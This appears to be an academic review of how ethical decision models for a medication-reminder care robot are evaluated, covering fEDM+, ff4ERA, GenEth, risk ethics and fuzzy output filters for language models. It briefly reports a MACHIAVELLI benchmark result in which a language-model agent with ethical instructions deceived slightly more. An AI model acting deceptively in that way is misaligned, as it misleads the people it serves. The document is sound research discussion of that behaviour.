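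An adjustment made for one patient also affects others. One example is the earlier patient who fully meets the conditions for medium risk and meets those for high risk to degree 0.61. With the six original rules, the robot chooses to try again now, by 0.494 to 0.49. With the two raised factors, it chooses to try again later, by 0.63 to 0.52. This may well be better for her, but nobody considered her case when raising the factors.

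There have long been doubts about certainty factors, which became known through MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. It also proposed a new definition, under which a factor can be derived from a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A rule about medical risk could have a factor derived this way if "high risk" meant something a hospital could count, but a decision rule could not, because it expresses a moral judgement. The factors in decision rules can be calibrated only against people's judgements, which is a fair defence of adjusting them but makes the choice of people more important.

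### Is one agreeing stakeholder enough?

Dyoub and Lisi count the model as valid if, for every possible case, it satisfies at least one referent. They sensibly want to avoid treating a principled disagreement as a malfunction. Requiring unanimity would not work, because no single action satisfies all three stakeholders when the risk is between 60% and 80%. The results also show a hospital where people disagree. At 63.1% risk, for example, the clinician wants the robot to ask again now, while the advocate and the board want it to wait.

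However, the criterion is a very weak standard for passing. With the raised factor, the decision at 63.1% satisfies the clinician's requirements and so counts as valid, even though two of the three stakeholders object to it. An extremely permissive referent, with a tolerance of 1, would validate any action for any patient. Adding referents, even reasonable ones, can only make the test easier to pass, so a manufacturer whose robot failed could keep consulting people until somebody approved.

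The validity of decisions in different cases may also depend on different referents. Suppose the robot asks again immediately when the risk is 65% but waits before asking again when it is 75%. If we judge only the actions, both decisions are valid, because the clinician approves of the first and the advocate approves of the second. But the robot acts less urgently when the risk is higher, which none of the three referents wants. The advocate would wait in both cases, the clinician would ask again immediately in both, and the board would wait at 65% and ask again immediately at 75%.

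A hospital could avoid this by deciding before the test whose referent applies on each ward and holding the model to it in every case. It could also publish separate results for each stakeholder, so that patients could see how often the robot acts against the advocate's wishes.

### Ethicists and nurses

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers that describe 48 moral machines. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. The rest split about evenly between tests against some standard and formal proofs. The survey covers three possible standards for a test (expert opinion, non-expert opinion and the law) and finds problems with each.

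Experts can disagree even about fundamentals. But Tolmeijer and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the difficulty, because people largely agree on what is right in many everyday situations. They call for sets of typical cases from each domain, with answers that experts in that domain agree on.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name that derives principles from cases that ethicists have already decided. Anderson and Anderson evaluated it with what they call an ethical Turing test, which counts how often the program and ethicists choose the same action when given the same dilemmas. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

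One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without the ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program, so the test provides less evidence about new situations than the total suggests.

The ethicists disagreed most about the dilemma in the medication case, which is whether a health care worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision. Anderson and Anderson think a machine is less likely to be used for such a sensitive question, and argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. But under the fEDM+ criterion, this disagreement makes it easier for the robot's decision to count as valid.

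Nurses, like ethicists, have relevant expertise, since they know what happens when a patient refuses a tablet. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, a study of critical care nurses, participants accepted robots in direct patient care only under supervision and within limits. One thought that, for now, a robot should not give medication at all. The clinician in fEDM+ wants the robot to ask again immediately at 60% risk, but this nurse would presumably not have used a robot for the task.

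In another study, *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, professional nurses worried most about safety and extra work, while patients and relatives more often mentioned staffing levels. A referent written by one group would probably miss some of the others' concerns.

### The public, professional codes and the law

Two papers on public opinion study situations similar to the medication case. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, a short story about a patient with no cognitive problems who refuses an unpleasant medicine. The carer, either a human nurse or a robot, explains the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. The carer then either respects the patient's decision or tells her she will have to take the medicine. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

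| Rating of the carer | Respects the refusal | Overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral acceptance** | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| **Warmth** | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| **Competence** | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| **Trustworthiness** | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Using these answers as a referent requires choosing which rating to use. The participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they considered the carer who overruled it slightly more competent and trustworthy. The story doesn't vary how ill the patient is, so the answers can't be used to set the risk level at which the robot should insist. Soares and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances, and 70% of those who gave their sex were women, so the sample doesn't represent either country.

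People may also judge insistence differently when it comes from a robot rather than a human. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari, 2023) reports four experiments, with 2,150 participants in total, in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants found forced medication more acceptable from a human nurse than from a robot. Soares and colleagues found no such difference in moral acceptance, perhaps because nobody in their story uses force. A hospital that bases its referent on what people expect of human nurses could therefore end up with a robot that patients find too pushy.

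Public opinion can also be wrong, no matter how many people share it. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of slavery, which large parts of the world once considered morally acceptable. The law is more definite, but it doesn't cover most everyday moral questions. For example, lying is legal in most situations, but people would still be outraged by a care robot that constantly lied to them.

Professional codes are more specific. According to Soares and colleagues' summary of the international code of ethics for nurses, patients may refuse any treatment, and nurses should respect their choices and not try to act against their will. Nurses should also give patients the information they need and consider whether an impairment affects their ability to decide. One more conversation with better information would fit this code, but the unlimited repetition that the medication rules allow probably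 would not. A referent based on the code would need factors for what the patient has been told and whether she can decide for herself, and none of the three referents in fEDM+ has either factor.

### Newer ways of evaluating moral machines

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues is several years old, although *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) still described it as the only systematic review in machine ethics. Much of the newer work on evaluation concerns language models. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) argues that existing tests mostly compare a system's answers with those people have defined as correct, or look for violations of set limits. Such tests can catch serious failures, but they are poor at distinguishing real moral reasoning from imitation of the expected verdicts. Fuzzy rules have an advantage here because anyone can read how the robot reached its decision.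 The criticism still applies to adjusting the certainty factors, which brings the model closer to the expected verdict without giving it a better reason for that verdict.

Some researchers ask people to judge the explanation as well as the verdict. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared pairs of answers about why certain actions were right or wrong. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. People rated the model's answers more highly. This kind of test could show whether patients find the explanations in fEDM+ helpful, but not whether those explanations are accurate, since a persuasive explanation may not reflect how the robot decided.

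Evaluators can also run the same system with and without its moral component. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) does this with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which players choose how the story continues. A language-model agent with ethical instructions did slightly worse on deception than the same agent without them, but behaved more morally in the other categories. A hospital could similarly compare the care robot with a simple reminder device that asks once and records the answer. The robot's rules would be justified if its patients missed fewer important doses and felt no more harassed. Close agreement with its referents would matter little if patients missed just as many of those doses.

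Dyoub and Lisi plan to compare fEDM+'s decisions with those of expert panels on realistic cases, and to hold workshops where patients, clinicians, ethicists, engineers and regulators can revise the referents. For the panel comparison to be informative, the experts should decide each case before they see the robot's answer, and the designers should not have used those cases to set the certainty factors. The designers should also report how often the experts agree with one another. If two doctors give the same answer in only 70% of cases, a robot that matches one of them 70% of the time does about as well as a colleague would.

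## What these models capture of moral judgement and what they leave out

A robot whose decisions match those of a panel of doctors may still ignore something all the doctors care about if none of the test cases involves it. People who judge a risky act usually consider at least eight things. The table phrases each as a question about the patient who refuses her medicine and lists what the published models offer for it.

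| Consideration | Question about the patient | Fuzzy-rule models | Models that compare actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seriousness** | How ill could she become? | Membership degrees and risk levels | Severity numbers, or only ranks in ETHAN |
| **Context** | Why did she refuse? | Only the listed factors | Only the predicted outcomes |
| **Distribution** | Who bears the risk, and who benefits? | Nothing | A separate risk for each road user in the driving planners |
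| **Consent** | Has she agreed to reminders? | Competence and clarity of refusal in *ff4ERA* | Nothing specific |
| **Absolute duties** | Is there anything the robot must never do? | Possible with a rule that bypasses the risk level | Strict priorities and absolute bans |
| **Responsibility** | Who is to blame if she is hurt? | Nothing | Less weight for road users who cause danger |
| **Time** | How often has the robot asked? | Long-term consequences, but not past visits | Plans of several steps in Kolker and colleagues' later program |
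| **Disagreement** | What if her doctor and her advocate differ? | Several referents, but only in testing | Several moral theories, ranked or tied |

Seriousness is the easiest to represent, since most of the models already put it on a scale. Context is harder because it is open-ended. The patient may refuse because the tablets make her sick, because she is fasting, or because she took one an hour ago. Designers can add factors only for the reasons they think of in advance.

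Context also affects how sure the robot needs to be. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty, after which he might say he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably answer that he isn't certain. Similarly, the robot can assume that the patient has missed today's vitamin tablet, but it should not assume this so readily about a drug that is dangerous in a double dose. In the fuzzy models, a rule's certainty factor stays the same whatever is at stake.

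### Taking a risk and imposing one

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a bad event by its severity and add up the results. Hansson argues that this leaves out the relationships between people. A person can take a risk, run one or impose one on somebody else, and the difference matters morally. The patient who refuses a tablet takes a risk with her own health, while the robot that keeps asking her to take it imposes a risk on her.

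The medication models don't distinguish the risks a patient takes with her own health from the risks the robot imposes on her, and this distinction can change the decision. With the invented figures used earlier and a 6% chance of relapse, trying again later scores 4.5 (2.0 for relapse plus 2.5 for pressure) and accepting her refusal scores 4.8, so a robot that minimises expected harm tries again later. If the designers give the risks she takes with her own health half the weight, accepting scores 2.4 and trying later scores 3.5 (1.0 + 2.5), so the robot leaves her alone. The half weight is arbitrary, but weighting both kinds of risk equally is also a moral choice.

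Adding up expected harm also leaves out who suffers it. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one person can repair the leak. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so minimising expected deaths means sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to send him, because that would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

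The fuzzy models can't represent this objection because they score each kind of harm without recording who suffers it. If each of the robot's visits wakes the patient in the next bed, the designers could add "lost sleep" to the list of harms. But the score would be the same if the visits woke the patient who refused instead.

Expected values are easier to defend when there are many similar decisions. If compulsory seat belts lower the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, then about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. A hospital with thousands of refusals could make the same argument. But an individual patient may face only a few such decisions, and other patients' good outcomes don't compensate her for a bad one.

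Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it. If any larger benefit could override it, one person could suffer for another's gain. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed, she could forbid almost all traffic, since a stranger's drive is of no use to her. A better rule lets people exchange risks when the whole arrangement benefits each of them. But even this would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson provisionally concludes that the risk must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

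To apply this to the care robot, the hospital would need facts about the whole ward. The robot's persistence might mainly save the nurses time, or the patients it visits most might benefit least. A patient could then fairly complain even if every visit to her had an acceptable score. The fuzzy rules can't reveal such a pattern because the robot applies them to one patient at a time.

Hansson points out that a consent test would give everyone a veto over everyone else's driving and heating. Hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under fair conditions, is also problematic because people follow different rules when they decide about risk. The medication case largely avoids both difficulties, because the patient is the person most exposed to the robot's insistence, and a nurse can ask her what she agrees to. When she enters hospital, she could agree to two reminders a day, or to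 none once she has made up her mind. The published models have no input for such an agreement. Dyoub and Lisi mention that future versions of fEDM+ could include changing conditions of consent.

### A ban that two permitted acts can break

Some people hold that certain acts are forbidden whatever good they would do. A hospital might decide, for example, that the robot must never coerce a competent patient. But the robot can only estimate the probability that another visit would amount to coercion. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolutist moral theories can't deal with such uncertainty. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose.

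Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how likely coercion must be before the ban rules out a visit. If any chance is enough, the robot can hardly speak to the patient at all, but if certainty is required, the ban never applies. The natural compromise is a limit, such as a 10% chance.

Suppose each visit has an 8% chance of being coercive, independently of the others, and does enough good to be worthwhile. Every visit is then within the limit. But the chance that at least one of two visits is coercive is

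1 − (1 − 0.08)² = 0.154

or about 15%. The robot may visit in the morning whether or not it visits in the evening, and in the evening whether or not it visits in the morning, but it may not do both.

This would be unsurprising if one visit changed the effect of the other, as in Huemer's example of a bomb that is safe if someone cuts either of its two wires alone but explodes if she cuts both. But the visits are independent, so it is hard to see why permission for each isn't permission for both.

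The medication rules treat every refusal as if it were the first, so in practice they miss risk that builds up over repeated visits. If designers added a 10% limit on the risk of coercion, it would apply to each visit separately. After 30 visits at 8% each, the chance that the robot had coerced the patient at least once would be 92%, though no visit had exceeded the limit. A limit on the risk of each path a self-driving car takes has the same weakness over a long drive.

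### Replies to the problem

One reply is to apply the risk limit to whole sequences of acts. Huemer objects that this would shut down the courts. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and judges convict only if the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. If every case is at that maximum, the combined risk passes 5% after 1,026 convictions.

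It is also unclear whose acts should count. If only a jury's own verdicts count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence must be about 99% sure next time, while a new jury needs to be only 95% sure. In the hospital, a nurse may have asked the patient twice before the robot arrives, and the robot should probably count those visits for the patient's sake.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individuals, so risks to different people should not be added together. If the robot visits two patients and each faces an 8% risk of coercion, nobody faces more than 8%, so both visits are permissible. This helps to defend the courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people but put each individual at only a small risk. The reply doesn't cover repeated visits to one patient.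 Huemer concedes that such cases may seem less troubling because they are rarer, but a care robot faces them routinely.

For one patient, though, a limit on the whole sequence seems right. The hospital can give each patient an allowance, and each visit uses up some of it. Designers would have to give up the principle that acts that are permissible separately are also permissible together, but the patient would be better protected.

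A limit on the risk to each person gives odd results when many people are at risk. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a 10% limit per person, the soldier may destroy the city but may not shoot the man. Under the same limit, the hospital could not allow a single visit with an 11% risk of coercion, but it could install software certain to coerce 900 of its 10,000 patients, chosen at random, because each would face a risk of only 9%. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on the total risk.

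Other absolutists forbid only intended harm, not harm foreseen as a side effect. The designers might then argue that the robot's purpose is to inform the patient and that any pressure is incidental. Huemer answers that uncertainty remains, because an agent may not know whether the person it intends to harm is innocent. Similarly, if the robot may deliberately pressure patients who lack competence, the designers must still decide how likely it must be that a patient lacks competence before the robot may pressure her.

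The choice of 10% as the limit, rather than 9% or 11%, also needs a justification. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a limit from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In the paper's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table shows the probability of reaching each level if there is a 50% chance that a promise was made.

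| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paint the house** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Go to the game** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates, so going to the game would be wrong. If the chance of a promise were only 40%, the game would have a 60% chance of reaching 20, against 40% for painting, and neither option would dominate. The threshold for painting to dominate in this simple case is therefore 50%.

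The calculation gives the same limit for coercion only if leaving the patient alone counts as infinitely good when a visit would have been coercive. If leaving her alone merely avoids a wrong, dominance rules out a visit only when coercion is certain. Even a 50% limit would be very permissive in patient care. Tarsney also proposes a solution to the problem of combined acts and calls it principled but intuitively imperfect.

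Huemer prefers to give up absolute bans. If coercion that is sure to happen counts against a visit with weight W, a probability p of coercion counts with weight p × W. With W = 100, a visit with an 8% chance of coercion has a weight of 8 against it and two such visits have 16, so there is no threshold that two small risks can cross together. But a large enough benefit can then justify coercion even when it is sure to happen. *ff4ERA* makes a similar trade-off when it multiplies each harm's risk level by an importance weight.

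In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) separates duties from benefits. An agent first discards acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then chooses the act with the highest expected value from the rest. In the medication case, the robot could discard any action with more than 3 units of expected harm from pressure. With the original 5% chance of relapse, this rules out trying again now. Of the two remaining actions, accepting has the lower expected harm. A health benefit can no longer justify pressure above the limit. But two later visits with 2.5 units each would pass separately and exceed the limit together, so designers should apply the limit to the robot's plan for the whole day.

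Dennis and colleagues' consequence engine gives humans strict priority over the robot, which seems workable only because the engine treats its simulated outcomes as certain. If it used probabilities under the same rule, the robot would have to accept its own destruction to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of bruising someone.

### Responsibility and time

Many formal models assume an answer about responsibility. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, present a program that judges decisions by several moral theories. They assume that the machine is responsible for its own decisions, but add that it can hardly be responsible for an outcome it could not predict. That exception excuses too much if it also covers the designers. The care robot can't predict how a tenth visit will affect the patient's trust, but only because its designers didn't give it a factor for past visits.

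Dyoub and Lisi suggest that supervisors use the robot's records to check whether its decisions increasingly favour one principle. That could help a hospital notice that autonomy rarely features in the robot's decisions. To establish who is responsible, the hospital would also need to record who approved each rule and who decided not to add a limit on visits.

Dyoub and Lisi also suggest using temporal logic, a notation for stating what happens before, after or until something else. It could express a rule such as "after two refusals, don't ask again until a nurse has seen the patient". It could also represent obligations that change and harms that appear late.

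Designers must decide how far ahead the robot should look. Bonnemains and colleagues note that no machine can assess every consequence for everyone, so their program considers only the people and goods involved in the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected-value methods face a similar difficulty because even ordinary choices have many long-term, indirect effects.

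Outcome data may not reveal slow harms either. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 patients would come to distrust medical treatment anyway, and the robot's insistence raises this to 105. Hansson uses the same proportions for a chemical that causes lung cancer, and points out that nobody could distinguish such an increase from random variation among 1,000 people. The robot would have harmed five patients, but the hospital would see no reason in its figures to change the rules.

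### Does risk assessment avoid choosing a moral theory?

Recognising a risk already requires moral judgement, which is the objection to Dyoub and Lisi's case for starting from risks instead of theories. Someone who counts a violation of autonomy as a harm, even if the patient feels fine, has taken a position that some consequentialists reject. Adding up harms across people, or setting a limit that no benefit can override, also means taking a side in a moral dispute. Hansson (2013) writes in *Risk* that many risk assessments contain moral values that people need to identify and state explicitly.

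Bonnemains and colleagues demonstrate how much can depend on such choices. In their example, a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher detects a missile heading for a shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves an allied factory exposed. Or it can destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians. Their program gives these verdicts:

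| Moral theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods** | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Deontological** | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| **Double effect** | Unacceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

The program reaches a utilitarian verdict only if it ranks people above goods, whatever the size of the harm. The deontological verdict depends on the designers' decision to label both actions good. Under the doctrine of double effect, the drone is not allowed to block the missile because its own destruction would be the means of saving the civilians. This seems wrong for a machine, and Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether people should expect it to sacrifice itself.

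The last cell of the table depends on the version of the proportionality test. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. One version requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, so destroying the launcher passes. The other requires each benefit to have at least one harm proportionate to it, so destroying the launcher fails, because the drone's survival is also a benefit. The decision would pass if it saved only the factory, so this version can reject a decision because it does more good.

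Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that formal notation does not remove subjectivity but makes it easier to locate. Their list of places where it enters also fits the medication case:

| Where judgement enters | Example from the medication case |
|---|---|
| **Facts** | The robot rates the patient's mood but not her reason for refusing |
| **Value judgements** | Missing a dose counts as a risk, but another visit does not |
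| **Preferences** | Physical harm has more weight than loss of trust |
| **Proportionality** | High risk justifies asking again immediately |
| **Aggregation** | The most dangerous sign counts, not the sum of all the signs |

The best reply to the objection is that the method still requires moral choices but divides them into small ones that people can find and change. Dyoub and Lisi similarly write that a stakeholder can dispute one rule or certainty factor without rejecting the whole system. People can also agree on a rule for different reasons. In fEDM+, for example, all three referents accept a low-risk refusal even though they rank the principles differently.

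But some choices affect the whole model. Multiplying harm by certainty changes how every score is calculated, and rating the patient's situation instead of each action shapes the entire design. A missing harm is also hard to notice, because the specification has no line to dispute. And only people who can read the notation can see the choices. A patient could understand the six medication rules after a short explanation, but probably not the effect of using a maximum instead of a sum. Risk assessment can therefore proceed without agreement on a moral theory, but it isn't neutral between theories.

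### Prose guidance and fuzzy filters for language models

Developers of language models often describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose such a document told a care robot's language model to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, and whether the person at risk has agreed to it. The model could then respond to a reason no designer had listed, such as tablets that make the patient sick. It could also take account of what she said yesterday, if it had a record of the conversation.

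Guidance written in prose is less exact than the fuzzy rules. Nobody can list every case the guidance covers, as one can with the nine combinations in the medication model, or prove that a higher risk never leads to a less urgent response. A model following the guidance might also treat two similar refusals differently because the patients used different words. Absolute bans are still a problem in prose. If the guidance includes the rule "never coerce a patient", the model still has to decide how likely coercion must be before the ban applies, and whether to count earlier visits.

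Dyoub and Lisi propose using fEDM to filter the output of learning systems, combining the flexibility of those systems with the exactness of fuzzy rules. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, would propose an action. fEDM would assess the action together with the facts of the case, and block it or suggest an alternative if the ethical risk exceeded a threshold. It would also check a language model's draft replies and block or flag the risky ones. They leave both uses to future work and report no test of either.

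The published medication rules could not be used as they stand to filter an agent's proposals, because they rate the risk of the patient's situation rather than of the proposed action. If a patient who refuses medication is severely ill and in a bad mental state, the risk is high whether the agent proposes to accept her refusal, come back later or ask again now. A filter that blocked high-risk proposals would therefore block all three. It would need either rules about the risk of each action or a comparison between the proposal and the action that fEDM recommends.

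Language models present a further difficulty, because fuzzy rules need numbers and a draft reply is text. Suppose the draft says, "Your daughter will be so disappointed if you don't take it." Before the autonomy rules of *ff4ERA* can be applied, a person or program has to decide whether the sentence's insistence is 3 or 8 out of 10. Dyoub and Lisi don't explain how to assign that score.

Dennis and Fisher noticed a similar gap in 2018. The systems they surveyed gathered evidence with very simple methods or relied on somebody to supply the facts in a suitable form. They propose a separate module for each ethical concern, such as safety or privacy, which would turn raw evidence into statements that a central program can reason about. One system they describe monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and uses cues such as raised voices to decide when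 to step in. But insistence is much harder to measure than a raised voice, and the sentence about the daughter could put heavy pressure on the patient even if spoken gently.

Another language model could supply the ratings, but the filter would then depend on the kind of system it is meant to check. Verifying the rules would not show whether the ratings were right. Because of the gap in the autonomy rules of *ff4ERA* described earlier, even an error of 0.2 in the competence rating could determine whether the patient sees the reply.

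To test the filter, the hospital could first have several nurses rate the same draft replies independently and check how often their differences change the filter's decision. It should then count the harmful replies that get through and the harmless ones that are blocked. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies put improper pressure on a patient, and the filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 5% of the rest. It would block 90 harmful replies and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the blocked replies would be harmless. Some of those might have told a patient something she needed to know. The hospital should also test the language model with its prose guidance alone, because the filter is worth adding only if it stops enough of the harmful replies that the model still produces with that guidance.
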